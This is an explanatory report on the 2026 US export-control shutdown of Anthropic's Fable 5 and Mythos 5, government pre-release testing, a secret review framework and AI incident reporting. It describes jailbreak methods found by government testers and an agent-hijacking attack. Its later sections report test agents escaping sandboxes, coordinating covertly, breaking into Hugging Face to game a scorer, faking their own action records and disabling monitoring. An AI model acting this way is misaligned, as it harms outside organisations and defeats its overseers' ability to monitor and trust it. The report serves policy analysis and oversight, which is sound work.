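The letter barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a Commerce Department licence, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. Bloomberg saw a copy and reported that Lutnick gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary, in a story carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The report independently confirms Anthropic's complaint that the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern. Officials may have explained more by phone, but Anthropic had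 no written allegation to rebut.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular activity. Export rules normally apply to every company that deals in a listed product. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They suit an emergency because officials can act within hours and without publishing anything, but the lack of publication also makes it hard for outsiders to find out what evidence the officials had.

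The letter rests on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a person that specific exports or transfers need a licence.

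Lawyers have questioned whether either provision fits. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that Section 744.22 deals with military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The order covered nationals of every foreign country, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He told Herrera and Nolan that Congress and the department had never designed these powers for public AI systems, least of all for ones that users access online without downloading. He also raised a possible conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

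In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress also asked whether the Commerce Department had gone through the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act before it treated the models as an emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified at a House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reports.

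Kessler's testimony is one of the few public statements about the decision by a named official. Bessent and Cairncross took part in the calls, so the testimony does not mean that Commerce acted alone. But conversations among senior officials on a Friday afternoon were a much weaker check than a formal review, which would have let other agencies ask for Amazon's report, test it and record any doubts.

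### Why everyone lost access

Formally, Americans could have gone on using both models, but they lost access because of a principle in US export law called a deemed export. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if the person is in California. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the regulations define foreign nationals as people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and also include organisations incorporated abroad.

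A machine tool manufacturer can comply with such a rule by checking who its customers are. Anthropic had deployed a model to hundreds of millions of people and had no reliable way to verify their nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. If it had kept serving everyone, it would have violated the rule each time a foreign visitor or a customer abroad used Fable 5. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the rule also covered foreign nationals inside the country. Building an identity check system would have taken time and raised privacy problems. The company therefore switched both models off for all users by about 10 pm.

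The rule also applied to Anthropic's employees, many of whom are foreign nationals. Axios reported that staff felt the effects immediately. Taken literally, the order kept some of the people who knew the model best from using it while the company had to investigate and repair the flaw.

A US official's account to Axios suggests that the administration intended the general shutdown, rather than causing it by accident because officials didn't understand how an online product works. According to the official, Amodei read the letter, then called Lutnick back and told him that it effectively meant taking the models offline. Lutnick answered that this was the goal. A second official supported this version on the Friday, telling Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. If these accounts are accurate,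 the administration used a rule about foreigners because it would force the company to withdraw the models for everyone.

### How the order was undone

During the first few days, Anthropic could not easily tell what it had to do to get the models back online. Sacks wanted the company to fix the jailbreak. The official who spoke of hardening the government's systems had named a condition that Anthropic could not meet. Herrera and Nolan relay press accounts that officials insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, although many security experts say no known technique achieves this for any model. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, without perfect safeguards, the matter might depend on the company changing its attitude.

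Talks began immediately. Amodei spent the weekend on the phone, and Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, spoke several times with Lutnick and Cairncross. Senior technical staff had reached Washington by Sunday 14 June. Officials told Axios that the Commerce Department would meet Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic on Monday, and that the company would also meet the CIA and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Fortune reported that these talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and set up a joint method for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

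Most of the account of what happened next comes from one US official who spoke anonymously to Axios. The official said Anthropic's engineers arrived wanting to show that they had already resolved everything and were only fine-tuning the changes. CAISI and the NSA tested the changes and found them insufficient, so the company made more. The agency heads then approved the result one after another. Another source said Brown and government specialists went line by line through how the models behaved under stress. The government's own testers were now examining the model and could reject a repair for technical reasons, whereas on the 12 June calls cabinet members and a chief executive had argued about what a report meant.

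Anthropic's account describes close cooperation with the government and does not mention any rejected repairs. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts could both be true, since testers could admire the safeguards as a whole and still find that the first changes let through too much of the behaviour in Amazon's report. But Anthropic is reporting praise for its own safeguards, and the claim about rejected repairs comes from an official whose government had to justify an 18-day restriction.

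The new safeguard is a classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic found that it stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still provide information, though not in enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. It made users meaningfully safer only if Fable 5 could help attackers more than weaker models could, which was the point the two sides disputed. If weaker models could do the same work, as Anthropic's tests suggested, the change inconvenienced programmers and barely hindered attackers.

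Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5. This version, which had no cyber safeguards, came back before Fable 5, the public version that had them, presumably because officials knew exactly who would be using Mythos 5. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns. Fable 5 became available around the world the next day.

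The government still influenced who could use the models after the legal controls ended. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with officials about giving Mythos 5 to more of its partners in the United States and abroad. OpenAI was affected too. It was holding back GPT-5.6 and discussing the release with the government every day, a source told Axios, but it had no view of the talks between Anthropic and the White House, so it had to negotiate without knowing what repairs or promises had satisfied officials.

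### What Anthropic promised

When it announced the restoration, Anthropic made four commitments to the government, which built partly on work that the two were already doing.

- Before releasing a model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will work beside the government's evaluators during the tests.
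- When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify the relevant officials and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response. It will also share its reports on threats before publishing them, and take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June 2 executive order created.
- It will set up teams to work on research priorities shared with the government, and provide computing power for the government's own tests.
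- It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The first commitment would give officials more knowledge of their own to weigh against a warning like Jassy's. It is hard to say how much this would have helped in June, because the government had already taken part in testing Fable 5's safeguards, and the people who made the decision may not have known about the results or trusted them. Early access helps in an emergency only if the testers' findings reach the officials making the decision.

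The second promise depends on what counts as "significant". Anthropic regarded Amazon's finding as minor from the start, so under the same promise it might have decided that there was nothing to report. The company has begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which could make that decision depend less on its own opinion.

The four commitments cover only Anthropic's own actions and don't require the government to tell a lab what evidence it has, or to put its reasons in writing before it orders a model offline. In the same announcement, Anthropic asked for regulation of that kind that would apply equally to every frontier developer.

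## How much can officials learn from briefings and tests before release?

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic's first promise was to give government partners more access to new models before release. How much this helps depends on the kind of access. Officials can learn about an unreleased model in four main ways, which differ in who chooses the questions and who runs the model.

| Kind of access | What officials get | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
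|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | The lab's staff describe the model and answer questions | That the model exists, and what the lab believes and will say about it | Anything the lab leaves out or has not noticed |
| Document review | Test reports, safety policies and sometimes raw results | Whether the lab's conclusions follow from the tests it describes | Whether the tests ran as described, and what other tests would find |
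| Supervised access | Time with the model on the lab's systems, in a version the lab chooses | That the model does a particular thing | How other versions behave, or the same one in ordinary use |
| Independent testing | Testers choose the tasks, run the model and score the results | How the model or its safeguards did on those tasks | Uses and attacks that nobody tried |

A document commits a lab to more detail than a briefing does, and outsiders can compare it with others. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how open and verifiable the reporting is and does not evaluate the models. Readers with only the document can rarely catch a mistake in how the lab ran a test. They could not have known, for example, that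 the Fable 5 card described a grading change for one benchmark, BenchCAD, that was missing from the runs behind the published scores. Anthropic later corrected the card.

Supervised access and independent testing overlap in practice because even independent testers usually depend on the lab for the model. If the lab can read the logs, an intelligence agency may hold back the questions that would reveal most about its concerns.

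### How the terms of a test limit the result

Testers learn most when they have several versions of the same model. If the public version refuses to write an exploit, the safeguards may have worked or the model may lack the skill. Testers can tell which by trying a version without safeguards, which also shows them what a successful jailbreak would unlock. They still need the protected version to test how hard a jailbreak is to find.

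Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes this range of versions. Their testers also received lists of prohibited requests, notes on known weaknesses and live access to the classifiers' scores, so they could see how close each attempt came and adjust the next. The testers found that falsely claiming human review had taken place could get a request past the early classifiers. They also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges to avoid detection, and Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of patching that one attack.

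Giving testers special access makes the results harder to apply to real attackers. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's defences against biological misuse in May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers could read the reasoning of the company's internal monitoring models and worked with account bans switched off. Towards the end, they could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing one set off a large number of moderation flags. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably catch a real attacker who tried this. An official who heard only that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks would overestimate the danger. Even after learning about the monitoring, the official should ask whether an attacker could avoid detection by spreading the attempts over many accounts.

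Time for testing matters just as much. In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and websites for its user. Early access helped CAISI's team understand the system, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two software flaws but at first thought OpenAI's protections made them useless to attackers. After further work, the team combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which planted content redirects the AI system, and succeeded about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of learning of it. If CAISI had stopped at its first conclusion, officials would have received a reassuring report on a product that attackers could exploit.

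### US testing and the Mythos briefings

US government testing began with agreements that the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release. NIST, its parent agency, said the institute would also work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Later that year the US and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its December release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarised the findings for the public and was accompanied by a longer technical report.

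The institutes published that report by choice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the NIST agreements did not provide for public transparency about tests or include every frontier company.

Most of the 2025 work consisted of finding and fixing flaws. The UK AI Security Institute says it works with developers to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks and to help developers secure their systems. Testers can do both without judging whether a model is safe enough to release. The accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI published that year list vulnerabilities and fixes but do not mention a standard the models had to meet.

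Senior officials learned about Mythos Preview through briefings from Anthropic before selected organisations received the model in April 2026. Anthropic held back a general release because it feared that the model's skill at finding software flaws could lead to unprecedented attacks on critical infrastructure, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*. Officials could learn from a briefing that the model existed and that Anthropic was worried about it, but not whether Anthropic had measured it correctly. The company itself had found oversights late in its testing.

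Officials soon had some influence over who could use the model. According to NAM, Anthropic said in the week of the June 2 executive order that the administration was allowing it to expand access to Mythos. That wording suggests an informal permission system was operating before the agencies had designed a formal one.

### The abandoned draft and the June 2 executive order

President Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. The White House postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The draft proposed a 90-day review, which the signed order cut to 30 days. Before the draft, some officials had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines. But both versions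 ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

David Sacks had urged the president to shelve the May version of the order, but he welcomed the June version because labs could comply "without delaying new model releases" (quoted by NAM). A commentator quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, thought Sacks had won only a delay, since the president went on to sign practically the same document. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the think tank CSIS, instead took the order as evidence that supporters of faster AI development were still in charge.

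People could read the order so differently because it left most of the substance to federal agencies. The text in the Federal Register gave them 60 days, until 1 August, to produce the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose which trusted partners receive it early.

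The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model with dangerous biological capabilities but modest hacking ability could fall outside it. It also measures what a model can do, whereas the dispute over Fable 5 was about how well its safeguards held. A test of the underlying capability would not distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5. The order does not name CAISI, which had been testing frontier models since 2024. The Commerce Department takes part in consultations on the framework through the director of NIST, but the order does not list it among the bodies the NSA director consults when deciding which models are covered.

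The order offers the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Thirty days is the maximum, so a lab that gave officials two days would still be within the terms. The access period also ends at the first release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. By comparison, UK AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August 2025, much longer than 30 days. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify risks, and that major developers could decline to take part.

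However, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Skadden, warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a developer that declines to join the framework may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as a trusted partner. They also tell customers to prepare for possible delays to new models. That advice conflicts with Sacks's assurance, unless labs can run the government's review alongside their own final tests.

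The disclaimer of licensing prevents agencies from using the order's section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory licence, but it does not affect their powers under other laws, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used ten days later. Under another clause, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a lab could not sue simply because officials had ignored the disclaimer. Just Security argues that, even without the disclaimer, the administration would have needed existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress to create a licensing system lawfully.

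### What the tests of Fable 5 left open

Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after the president signed the order. Agencies still had more than seven weeks to design the framework, so the government had no established test for the model to pass.

Testers had nonetheless spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* quotes Anthropic's launch statement that neither the public contest nor outside testing organisations had found a universal jailbreak. That was consistent with UK AISI's interim result, which was that its testers had made progress towards a universal jailbreak within days but had not reached one. An official who had heard only Anthropic's statement would have felt much safer than one who also knew the interim result.

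The contest's roughly 100,000 failed attempts could not rule out a later universal jailbreak. Suppose each attempt independently has the same small chance *p* of finding one. The chance that *N* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*N*, which for 100,000 attempts stays above 5% as long as *p* is below about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a million attempts by the public would be expected to produce about 30 universal jailbreaks, and attackers need only one because they can copy it. This calculation is not a forecast for Fable 5, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failures and automate their methods, while many casual attempts repeat each other.

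A larger obstacle was that the government and Anthropic had not agreed on what counted as passing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the shutdown for having no formal testing process behind it and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic had expected some narrow jailbreaks, so by its standard Amazon's finding did not justify a recall. The same finding was a failure by a stricter standard, under which users should never get help that the safeguards are meant to block, and more testing could not have settled which standard to use.

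The common severity scale that Anthropic announced when it restored the model addresses part of this problem. Anthropic published a detailed list of the harms that Fable 5's classifiers were and were not designed to prevent only after the model's return. Government testers may have seen such a list privately, as they did in 2025, but no published account of the 12 June calls mentions the cabinet members having one.

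Pre-release tests could still have helped that afternoon by providing a baseline. Government testers with an unprotected copy of Fable 5 could have given it and several weaker models the same tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws, and recorded where Fable 5 was clearly better. They could not have predicted Amazon's prompts, but once Amazon's report arrived, officials could have checked whether its examples resembled tasks that weaker public models already handled. Anthropic made such a comparison only in the weeks after the shutdown.

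### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Fable 5 was still offline when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad release.

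It is unclear how much control officials had over the list of first users. OpenAI said it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which might just mean that it sent their names. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as entities the government had vetted, which is closer to approval.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the action against Anthropic worked as an implicit threat and made OpenAI's consent voluntary in name only. A more favourable reading is also possible, because the June 2 executive order provides for officials and developers to choose early users together, and the 12-day wait for clearance was well under 30 days. Limiting a launch also does less damage than withdrawing a model customers already rely on, because customers lose only something they expected to get.

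Under either reading, it is unclear whether the request rested on evidence. OpenAI's explanation and Altman's post did not name a dangerous capability or a failed test, and the framework was still more than a month from completion. Officials may have found something specific in GPT-5.6, or they may equally have been cautious about any strong new model two weeks after the Fable 5 shutdown. The difference mattered to OpenAI because it could fix a specific flaw but could do little about general unease except wait.

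### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, White House staff walked selected companies through it. Three sources told Axios that there were no plans to publish it and that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

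In August, the US nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participating companies, and the legal authority for the process. It sued four federal bodies on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages of records, but they revealed very little, the AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). In early November, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

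Outsiders therefore still lack basic facts. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed several unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces should count as one critic's view. But these questions lack public answers whether or not one shares his opinion of the administration.

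### The case for and against secrecy

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. If developers know the questions, they can train a model to do well on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the score less meaningful. A published threshold could reveal to adversaries which attacks the NSA considers hardest to stop. Reports on safeguards are even more sensitive, because a description of how testers got past a classifier can help attackers do the same. Labs would probably share less if they expected publication. The order provides for confidentiality and protection of their intellectual property, and without such terms a company might refuse to hand over an unprotected model or a list of known weaknesses.

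Keeping sensitive model details secret does not make them safe. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering them in federal systems would create a target for malicious actors.

Most critics want the government to publish the rules, not the test questions. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework. In their letter, quoted by Semafor, they said the government has a responsibility to share "the parameters of the process". Officials could explain who makes each decision, how long a review lasts, what happens after a bad result and how a company can challenge it, without releasing the questions.

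In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argues that secret rules favour the large companies that have read them, and reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* objected that most lab staff do not have security clearances. Even at the large companies, the engineers who build a model's safeguards may therefore be unable to read the standard that the model has to meet.

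Critics also fear favouritism. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials give one political party early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and refuse the other. It concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Published rules would make such abuse easier to detect. They would also help an honest administration prove that it treated two companies alike, which it cannot easily do now.

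The US government has become less open about test results as well as rules. According to people familiar with the matter cited in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), the administration told the Commerce Department's testing body in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. Officials with the right clearances can still read such findings. But the 12 June calls involved senior officials from several departments, and in such an emergency a classified result helps only if someone on the call has read it and is allowed to explain it to the others.

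## How does news of an AI incident reach a government?

News of an AI incident usually starts inside the company. A monitoring system or an employee detects something odd, and the staff on duty decide how serious it is and whether to alert anyone senior. Managers and lawyers then decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. If they do tell a government, someone there has to read the message, find a specialist who can judge it, and pass it to an official with the power to act.

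A report can stall at any of these points, and anyone who passes it on may shorten it or change its emphasis. Jassy's call to Bessent in June skipped most of the route. Two sets of incidents that came to light that summer, at OpenAI and Anthropic, show how the rest of the route works.

### How OpenAI missed its own break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with the usual safeguards switched off. The test environment should have had no open route to the internet. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's response, including what its staff knew, comes from the company's own technical report, published on 26 August.

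The trouble began at least two months earlier. In May, agents in training runs started leaving each other messages on an internal server that OpenAI had given them for installing software. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time an internal team saw both the messages and the internet access.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

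The server crashed late on 4 July, and a second alarm followed the next day. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and on 6 July told JFrog, the company that makes the software, about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point, or understand why communication between agents mattered. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, eight days before the second alarm, but the information had not reached the people who decided what to do next. They dealt with a compromised server, a familiar problem with a standard repair. If OpenAI had reported the matter to a government on 6 July, it would probably have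 described a software flaw that it had already fixed.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. A third alarm, on 19 July, concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies worked out what had happened by combining their evidence. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

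### Which authorities heard, and from whom

The first report to a government seems to have come from the victim, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company reported the break-in to law enforcement agencies. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, the FBI heard about the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

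The FBI therefore started with a break-in by an unknown attacker. Hugging Face recognised that AI agents had carried it out, but that didn't indicate that they came from a safety test at an American company. An expert quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said that if a foreign state had done the same thing, people would probably call it a dangerous act of cyber-espionage. During the four days between the two companies' announcements, an official could in good faith have mistaken the break-in for espionage by a foreign state.

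It is much less clear what OpenAI told the authorities. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, without naming them. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to OpenAI on 2 September that its reply to his questions had named no agency either. Neither statement establishes which authority OpenAI told or whether it did so before its public announcement. The timing matters because a White House that heard privately on 20 July could have asked questions before the press did.

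Federal officials and legislators were following the public story. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reports that the administration was monitoring events after the announcement. Ten days after the announcement, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI to request a briefing. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that what policymakers could learn about the break-in depended on voluntary disclosure.

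### What METR could examine

OpenAI allowed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in detail:

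- OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, about the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the benchmark itself had contributed.
- OpenAI chose the period under study, 26 June to 13 July.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR could state whether the removals affected its conclusions. It reported no important removals beyond those it described.
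- METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

The investigators' access improved during the investigation. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of that sample, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300, alongside more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. METR could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. Many transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

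METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Many had received impossible test problems and were looking for a way to trick the program that would score them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's first explanation, according to KQED, was that the models had gone looking for the answers.

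The investigators also found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked parts of the record of their own actions. The fakes they noticed were small experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. This matters to officials because anyone who reports an AI incident relies on such records to establish what happened.

The agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or how well the company had responded. The period under review also excluded the events of May and the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR could therefore explain why an agent joined the attack, but not why the alarm of 27 June failed to stop the test, which an official deciding whether to restrict OpenAI would need to know at least as much. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but that their report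 hardly touched on "OpenAI's organizational failures".

METR worked by invitation, and it also acknowledged that some of its decisions while drafting were influenced by concern that it might discourage other companies from letting investigators in, although it stood by its conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason for this concern. Still, METR had researchers inside OpenAI eight days after the announcement, and its second and third visits substantially changed its findings. No government body is known to have had comparable access by then.

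### How long Anthropic's incidents stayed hidden

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its old test runs. It began on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified the three break-ins by the next day. On 27 July it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the partner that had built the tests. It published its findings on 30 July, while still trying to reach one of the three organisations. The other two had not noticed the break-ins.

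A fourth incident took longer to come to light. In August, staff assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR found a set that the July search had missed. One test in that set, from January, had also led to a break-in. Anthropic disclosed the break-in on 9 September.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company recognised it | When the public heard | Time from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
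| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days from the start |
| Anthropic's first three | From April onwards | 24 July | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | 9 September | Seven to eight months |

In most of these cases, nearly all the delay came before the company knew what had happened. After recognising the first three break-ins, Anthropic took only six days to publish them. Its two announcements list affected organisations and testing partners among those it informed, but name no government authority.

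The delay may also have affected the June dispute. One of the break-ins involved Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 real computer systems then installed. Anthropic regularly runs tests of this kind before releasing a model, so this one probably took place before Mythos 5's release on 9 June. If so, Anthropic and the administration spent three weeks arguing about how dangerous the model was without either side knowing that it had already attacked a real company.

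Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, meaning that the models' aims and judgement were mostly sound. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they had been told that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. In September, after further experiments, the company concluded that the models had disregarded strong evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It said its original search and analysis were limited because it had wanted to disclose quickly. An official acting on the July explanation would have concentrated on the test equipment and given the models too little attention.

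In another case, a government was the first to know, so no company had to recognise the incident and choose to pass it on. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), UK AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

### What companies must report

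Three sets of rules require frontier labs to report some incidents, or soon will. California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. The EU's AI Act imposes a general duty to report, and its code of practice for general-purpose models adds deadlines for the companies that sign it.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
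|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission fines since August 2026 |
| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Modelled on California's list | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
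| Who must hear | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
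| What stays confidential | Individual reports; the state publishes anonymised summaries from 2027 | The office publishes annual reports | Trade secrets and other confidential information |

In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) accepts confidential reports of critical safety incidents, along with companies' periodic summaries of the risks from models they use internally. State law also allows members of the public to report incidents. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes the catastrophes the law is meant to address as those that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

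The break-in at Hugging Face fell well short of that. Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES deputy director, said at a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED reports that the law also excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running.

The exclusion is narrower than that suggests. It appears in the part of the law about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring, and it applies to evaluations designed to bring out that deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. However, the agents' fakery was aimed mainly at a benchmark's scoring program, and a report is due only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this case qualified as reportable. Snow gave his view 16 days before METR published its evidence that agents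 had tampered with their records. The company is also the first to judge whether it must report.

A later discovery at OpenAI looks closer to what the law describes. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the company reported in October that agents it was using internally, rather than testing, could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because individual reports are confidential, outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI also told Cal OES. CalMatters (2025) noted that the law's transparency measures do not give the public full visibility, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

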